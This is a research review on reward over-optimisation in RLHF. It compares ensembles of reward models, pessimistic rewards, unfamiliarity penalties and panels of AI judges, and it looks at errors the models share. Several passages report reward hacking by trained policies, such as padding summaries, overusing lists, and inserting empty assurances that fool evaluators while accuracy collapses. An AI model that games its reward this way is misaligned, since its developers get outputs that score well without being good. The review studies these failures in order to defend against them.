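Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used a single language model with three outputs, or heads, that each produced a score, and took the lowest score as the reward. Three full reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each have 3.9 billion parameters in total, while each extra head adds only a few thousand.

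They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and graded it with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-head minimum largely closed the gap, and its gold scores, averaged over three seeds, were similar to those from a minimum over three full models. The shared model needed only one pass through the comparisons, while they gave each full reward model three.

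Heads on a shared model need less compute than separate full models, but they all use the same internal features, so none of them can detect anything that the shared model fails to represent. If three heads still do as well as three full models, then full models that start from the same pretrained weights may add little useful disagreement. The main comparison also lacks a policy trained on the mean of the heads, so it does not separate the effect of taking the minimum from that of combining scores. Ahmed and colleagues chose three heads partly because they understood earlier work to have found no benefit from a fourth or fifth reward model, although Coste and colleagues had found that a fourth helped.

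### Ensembles built over several rounds

A developer who retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs can keep the old reward models and use them all as an ensemble. Each new member learns from responses the policy produced while exploiting earlier members, so the members differ in their data as well as their seeds. When the policy is trained on the ensemble's lowest score, an exploit succeeds only if every member scores it too highly.

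In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model from Coste and colleagues' experiments labelled pairs of its answers. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised the policy again for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight seeds, more than most studies in this field use.

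The best results came from the simplest approach, which trained one reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy in every round. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores of successive models was no better than using the latest model alone. Taking the mean or the minimum of the scores benefited most from increasing the reward models to 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round both methods came close to the single model trained on all the comparisons.

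Repetition alone helped a great deal. After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances, however the team combined the data. But the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth.

Taking the minimum lets a low score from the first reward model override higher scores from the others, even though the first model was never trained on anything like the later policies' answers and may underrate good ones. Wolf and colleagues' version of the rule also compares raw scores from models trained on different comparisons, and these scores may have different zero points. Pooling the data avoids both problems and requires only one reward model during policy training.

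### A 7-billion-parameter policy

Ensembles did worse in a test by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and used a gold model with 8 billion. The methods they compared with their own included ensembles of four reward models, using both the minimum and the variance rule. Most of the methods tested still over-optimised, as did the ensembles.

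This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 results, in which PPO also over-optimised against the minimum until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues treat the KL penalty and the ensembles as separate baselines, so they may not have tested the combination that worked best in 2023. They were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the ensembles carefully. Their explanation is still plausible, though. All four reward models may give overly high scores to responses unlike anything in the training data.

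They found evidence that unfamiliar responses matter. Along with each reward model, they trained a next-token predictor on the reward model's training data. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained a token that this predictor effectively ruled out. When responses were supported, the reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two was better 75.9 per cent of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test data. For unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.1 per cent, not far above chance. The policy gave more and more unsupported responses as training went on.

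Their remedy acts on single tokens. When the policy chooses an unsupported token, training sets the expected future reward to the lowest possible value, and it leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. An ensemble does not separate supported from unsupported choices, so it lowers the score of a familiar response whenever its members disagree and still scores an unfamiliar one highly whenever they all overrate it. With the token rule, the gold score kept rising at all three reward model sizes, even at distances from the reference policy where a KL penalty had failed. The predictor is one more output on the reward model, so it adds almost no computation.

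The token rule cannot correct a reward model that is wrong about familiar responses. It also depends on a cut-off, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. And because the rule excludes unfamiliar tokens, it also excludes some new phrases that would improve a response.

### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also build the pessimism into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

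[average r over best-of-n responses chosen by r] − [average r over the reference policy's responses] + β · L(r)

L(r) is the usual loss on the annotators' comparisons, and β here weights that loss, not a KL penalty. Each step samples 64 responses to a prompt and takes the one that the current reward model scores highest. Training then pushes that response's score down relative to that of the reference policy's response. The score stays high if the comparisons support it, because lowering it would increase the loss, but it can fall if they provide no evidence about it.

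The objective resembles that of Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) but omits the KL penalty. It also resembles the search for the weights w* in an ensemble, since both involve finding the reward under which optimisation gains least. Xu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee but do not state the convexity condition generally needed to exchange the maximum and the minimum.

In the experiments, policies with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise posts using reward models of the same size. Another language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the policy's win rate after PPO, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

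| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy. Training on the pessimistic reward did not, even though it moved the policy very far from its starting point. This is evidence that pessimism in the reward can replace a KL penalty. But the best result with the pessimistic reward is only 0.6 points above the best with the ordinary one. In direct comparisons with six other methods, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward won 50.1 to 72.0 per cent of the time.

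The pessimistic reward also raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling, from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent at n = 64. Reduced over-optimisation cannot explain much of that gain, because the win rate with the ordinary reward model never fell as n grew, going from 28.4 per cent at n = 16 to 34.2 per cent at n = 128. The extra training may instead have corrected errors that mattered from the start.

### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

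Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a reward model's scores more pessimistic for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical responses. The predictions are accurate for typical responses but tend to be poor for unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score and pick the response with the highest adjusted score.

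They drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter model. The questions have definite answers, so the true reward was whether the chosen response was correct, and no gold model was needed. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It had not seen the other two sets, which contain harder mathematics and a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

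| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation but did not quite eliminate it. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with the number of samples, but their table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked better. So part of the penalty's benefit comes from favouring typical responses, and how typical a response is may have nothing to do with how wrong the reward model is about it.

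One of their examples shows how this can happen. The instructions asked for the final number after a special mark. For a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the mark first out of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The penalty helped by detecting the missing mark, because answers in the right format are more often correct. The penalty would help less in a task where wrong answers look as typical as right ones.

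In one comparison, the predictors with the lowest prediction error gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. The penalty requires about as much computation as scoring each response a second time, which is less than an ensemble of five needs. Yu and colleagues do not include an ensemble in their main comparison, so it is unclear which method protects better for the same computation.

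### Several AI judges

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges that grade each response against written criteria. Judges from different companies differ in their data and pretraining, so an ensemble of them should be more diverse than five copies of one reward model.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two such judges to supply the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with an algorithm that samples eight responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the policy scored 0.296 after training with one judge and 0.338 with the other. Training on the mean of the two gave 0.307, worse than the better judge alone.

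The score rose to 0.347 when they discarded the roughly 5 per cent of responses on which the judges disagreed most. To discard a response, they replaced its reward with the average of the others in its group, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Suppose both judges give seven responses a 3 out of 5, but one gives the eighth a 5 and the other gives it a 2. Using the mean of 3.5 makes the eighth response more likely, using the minimum of 2 makes it less likely, and discarding it does neither. Discarding is a milder precaution than taking the minimum, since it keeps the policy from learning to exploit the more generous judge without teaching it to avoid every disputed answer.

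The best version also gave more weight to a judge that was confident in its rating, and scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also one of the two judges used to train this version, which could have raised its score, although training on GPT-4o-mini alone did not produce an especially high score. On the scientific benchmark the scores were 0.412 and 0.406, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 99. Liu, Harrington and colleagues did not include taking the minimum of the judges' ratings among their main strategies.

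Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested worst-case selection with five learned judges and best-of-n sampling. A model of 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 test problems, the minimum and the variance rule each picked a correct answer 13 times, the mean 12 times and the best single judge 9 times. A perfect selector would have succeeded 44 times. The difference between the minimum and the mean is well within chance. Five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points on average, but the choice of rule made no detectable difference to correctness. The winning score overstated the answer's quality more under the minimum than under the mean.

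The test was too small to rule out a useful advantage for the minimum. The model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, and 32 samples put much less pressure on the judges than the 12,500 in the 2023 study.

### Evidence at scale

None of these experiments used models close in size to current frontier models. The largest policy trained on the lowest score of several reward models had 7 billion parameters, and its gold score still fell. Barla and colleagues used models of up to 34 billion parameters. They based their pessimistic reward on the minimum in the 2023 study, but took the minimum over several policies' token probabilities instead of reward model scores. There is no known published experiment that trains a frontier-scale policy on the minimum of several reward models or AI judges, though developers may have run such experiments privately.

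| Study and setting | Rule | Did the true score still fall? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n up to 12,500 | Minimum or variance rule | No | Five reward models |
| Same study, best-of-n up to 12,500 | Mean | Only with noisy labels | Five reward models |
| Same study, PPO | Minimum or variance rule | Yes, but less; no with a KL penalty of 0.01 | Five reward models |
| Ahmed and colleagues, PPO | Minimum of three heads | Less than with one head; similar to three full models | One reward model with two extra heads |
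| Wolf and colleagues, four rounds of PPO | Mean or minimum over rounds | Slightly | Up to four reward models, with new labels each round |
| Dai and colleagues, PPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy | Minimum or variance rule | Yes | Four reward models |
| Same study and policy | Lowest value for unsupported tokens | No | One extra output |
| Xu and colleagues, PPO without a KL penalty | One pessimistic reward model | No collapse; final win rate of 40.8% | One extra stage of reward training |
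| Yu and colleagues, best-of-n up to 512 | Score minus a penalty for unfamiliarity | Yes, by 1.5 to 7.5 points instead of 3.0 to 15.6 | About one extra scoring of each response |
| Liu, Harrington and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Mean, discarding disputed responses | Final score only, above the best single judge | Two AI judges |
| Afrin and Shihab, best-of-n up to 32 | Minimum | Final result only, no clear difference from the mean | Five judges |

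## Errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

Taking the lowest of several scores corrects an overrated response only if at least one reward model does not overrate it. Suppose five reward models each overrate 20 per cent of bad responses, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five overrate the same bad response is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about three in 10,000. Now suppose that every model overrates the same 5 per cent of bad responses for a common reason, such as a confident tone, while independent errors account for the rest of each model's 20 per cent. All five models then overrate about 500 in 10,000 bad responses. Adding five more models of the same kind would reduce the rate to about 0.001 in 10,000 in the first case, but it would remain about 500 in 10,000 in the second.

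Each model's error on a response is the sum of a part c that all the models share and a part uᵢ of its own. If r* is the response's true reward, the lowest score is r* + c + min uᵢ, and the mean score is r* + c + the average of the uᵢ. Both include all of c. Taking the minimum usually lowers the score, because the lowest of several independent errors is usually negative. But if the models disagree about equally on every response, it lowers the scores of good and bad responses by about the same amount, and the ranking hardly changes.

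Disagreement also doesn't help if one model scores every response lower than the other models do, because the minimum is then always that model's score. The same is true of an ordered set of payment schemes, where the minimum is always the lowest scheme.

### What the scores alone cannot show

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect shared errors from the scores without outside information. If h is any function that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, then adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The developer therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a response really is better by h or every model overrates it by h.

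Disagreement between the models measures only the separate parts of their errors. Suppose five models have separate errors with a variance of 1, and the developer averages their scores. The expected variance between the five scores is 0.8, whether or not the models also share an error. But the variance of the average score's error rises from 0.2 to 1.2 if the models share an error with a variance of 1.

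The same limit applies to a theorem in favour of ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward r*, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws and that their errors on each response average out to zero. If the errors instead average out to some bias b, the same reasoning implies that the policy approaches the quality of one trained on r* + b, however many models the developer adds. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work.

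Finding c therefore requires an accurate separate measure of quality, because any errors in that measure look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned evaluators from different model families as outside measures. The two evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they would have led to conflicting conclusions about which responses the ensemble overrates.

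### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The most thorough study of shared errors in reward models is by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google (2023, revised 2024). They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version as a reward model five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. The sizes were 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. They built some ensembles from five models with different pretraining seeds, and others from five models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

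On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two of the largest models scored the same 16 Reddit summaries, they ranked the same one highest only 57 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 40 per cent if they did not.

Two evaluators judged the results. The first was a larger reward model trained on the same annotations as the ensembles. The second was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had never seen those annotations and was prompted to pick the better response. The table gives win rates, according to the first evaluator, for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models against the policy before reward training.

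| Task | Rule | Different pretraining | Same pretraining | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 85.3% |
| Assistant replies, n = 32 | Mean | 81.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| Assistant replies, n = 32 | Minimum | 79.2% | 78.8% | 77.9% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and using reward models with different pretraining always helped. Taking the minimum of the rewards did worse than taking the mean in all four comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall. The minimum was slightly ahead only in other comparisons, with small reward models on Reddit summaries, for example by 72.7 to 72.1 per cent at the smallest size with different pretraining.

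Reinforcement learning optimises harder against the reward models. With 770-million-parameter models and Reddit summaries, lowering the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of five models with the same pretraining. For the mean of five models with different pretraining, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.04, so different pretraining delayed over-optimisation in this experiment. But with the smallest reward models, the score fell in all three cases. The published results for reinforcement learning do not include the minimum over the ensemble.

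PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the first evaluator did, as one would expect if training on the same annotations had given the first evaluator some of the same faults as the models it evaluated.

### Exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the policies picked up during reinforcement learning. They compared single reward models of 770 million parameters with the mean of five such models that differed in pretraining.

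About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the annotators' data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50 per cent after training with the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and vaguer, with fewer numbers and so fewer chances to get one wrong.

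These results don't directly show what the minimum would have done, because the ensemble used the mean. Policies trained on each member alone also wrote longer Reddit summaries and vaguer news summaries, so the minimum would probably have rewarded these habits too. The outcome for lists is less clear, because only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about 50 per cent when used alone, and the other two might have kept it lower under the minimum.

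Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these shared errors to reward models extrapolating in similar ways. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for cases near the line between good and bad, but to be overconfident about cases far from their training data. Suppose five models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words, in which the longer one is usually a little better, and each model adds between 0.010 and 0.014 points per word. For a summary 100 words longer than usual, the models add between 1.0 and 1.4 points. They disagree more than they did about ordinary summaries, but even the lowest score is higher because of the extra length. Using the minimum score would stop the policy from padding only if at least one model had learned that length eventually stops helping, and the models can't learn that from this data.

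An earlier experiment suggested that shared pretraining was part of the problem. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles from a single pretrained model. They gave each member a different random final layer and, in most runs, a different random half of the comparisons. They used another reward model to generate the labels, so they knew the true probability of each preference and could measure the errors exactly. They checked whether the members disagreed most where their combined prediction was furthest from the truth.

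The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in error. Asking annotators about the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most was no better than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from one model were too similar. Later results from Google support this suspicion, since different pretraining seeds made ensembles more robust, but different seeds alone were not enough.

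### Why an earlier study found more protection

Coste and colleagues judged pessimistic ensembles more favourably, although their reward models differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. Both found that ensembles beat single models, and that over-optimisation still occurred under reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was weak or absent. But Coste and colleagues could stop it with a small penalty, and in their best-of-n experiments the ensemble's minimum score did better than its mean when labels were noisy.

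The most likely reason for the difference is the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the training data and to score the results, so any fault that the reward models learned from it counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotations as labels and scored the results with an evaluator that had not learned from them, so the scores could reveal flaws that the reward models had picked up from the annotations.

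Label noise also favoured the ensemble. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which produced scattered errors that five models with different seeds can often catch. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' advantage over a single model was larger with this noise than without it.

The amount of optimisation also differed. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, while the Google team stopped at 64. That may be too few for the mean to fail, so the table of win rates is weak evidence against the minimum under stronger optimisation. In reinforcement learning, however, the Google team trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight, while Coste and colleagues mostly stopped after 3,000 steps, which may be too early for a policy to find the exploits that the penalty would allow. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, any explanation of their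 different results is a judgement, apart from the effect of label noise.

### Errors shared by AI judges

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them in a panel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when they came from different developers.

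In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a shared error rate close to the invented 5 per cent. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. Some of these items are also hard for people, but most of the gap remained after Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed.

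A standard formula from survey statistics expresses such overlap as a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. However large the panel, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

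Stronger judges' errors were more correlated. On 400 comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. To check whether item difficulty could explain the overlap among frontier models, Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the small models failed on each item, and the correlation hardly changed.

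A developer still can't work out from an average correlation how often the minimum will fail. In the example of the five reward models with 500 shared failures, the correlation between any two models' errors is also 0.21. Another ensemble of five could have the same correlation and the same error rate of 20 per cent but no failure common to all five models, so the minimum would catch every bad response. This happens if 2,632 of the 10,000 bad responses fool exactly two models, 1,579 fool exactly three and the rest fool none, with the errors spread evenly over the models.

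Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 per cent. The 17 problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure of all 67 models. The models were also solving problems, not grading other models' answers as reward models do.

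These four studies measured how often judges or models fail together on ordinary items. None of them trained a policy against the judges, which tends to make shared failures more common because training selects for responses that score highly.

### Making the reward models differ

Pretraining several language models from scratch takes far more compute than fine-tuning one, so researchers have looked for ways to vary the ensemble's members with less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several. One is to keep a common base model and give each member its own small set of added weights throughout the network. In one comparison, this resisted reward hacking better than separate output heads did. Another is to average the weights of differently trained reward models. This may produce a more reliable reward model, but it leaves only one score, so there is no set of scores from which to take the minimum.

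Training the members on different data has not clearly helped. When Gleave and Irving gave each member a different random half of the comparisons, disagreement tracked error slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Each half still reflects the same annotators' habits. Wolf and his co-authors gave successive reward models data from different rounds of training, and found that one model trained on all the data worked at least as well.

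Mixing strong and weak judges adds more independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a frontier judge's errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of a small open model. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time. If five such judges erred independently, at least one would prefer the worse response in 87 per cent of comparisons. Under a minimum, one low score is enough to reject a response, so the small judges would block many good ones. The most accurate majority vote on that dataset came from the three strongest judges alone, despite their correlated errors.

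Adversarial training is meant to remove a reward model's errors rather than rely on other models to offset them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for responses that one reward model scores highly but on which two reward models disagree sharply. About 1,000 of these responses are added to the training data as rejected examples, and a new reward model is trained. After two rounds, the search no longer finds such responses. But because the search depends on disagreement, it misses responses that both models overrate. The training therefore mainly corrects errors that taking the minimum of the two models' scores would have caught anyway.

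Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, provide the most direct test of whether variety protects against a shared exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to how confidently an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but much later it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

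Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. The reward averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, which already gives a single low score considerable weight. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent and the fourth assigns 1 per cent, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned 31 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts did not test the minimum, which would have set the reward in this example at 1 per cent and could have delayed the collapse if one evaluator had kept assigning low probabilities throughout.

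Showing a single evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The problem itself does not show whether the evaluator has the answer, so a policy that habitually gives empty assurances risks a low reward on any problem. This result is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof that only outside information can expose a shared error. Developers can look up the answers to mathematics problems, but for a helpful reply or a good summary the nearest equivalent is a careful human judgement of the policy's current outputs.
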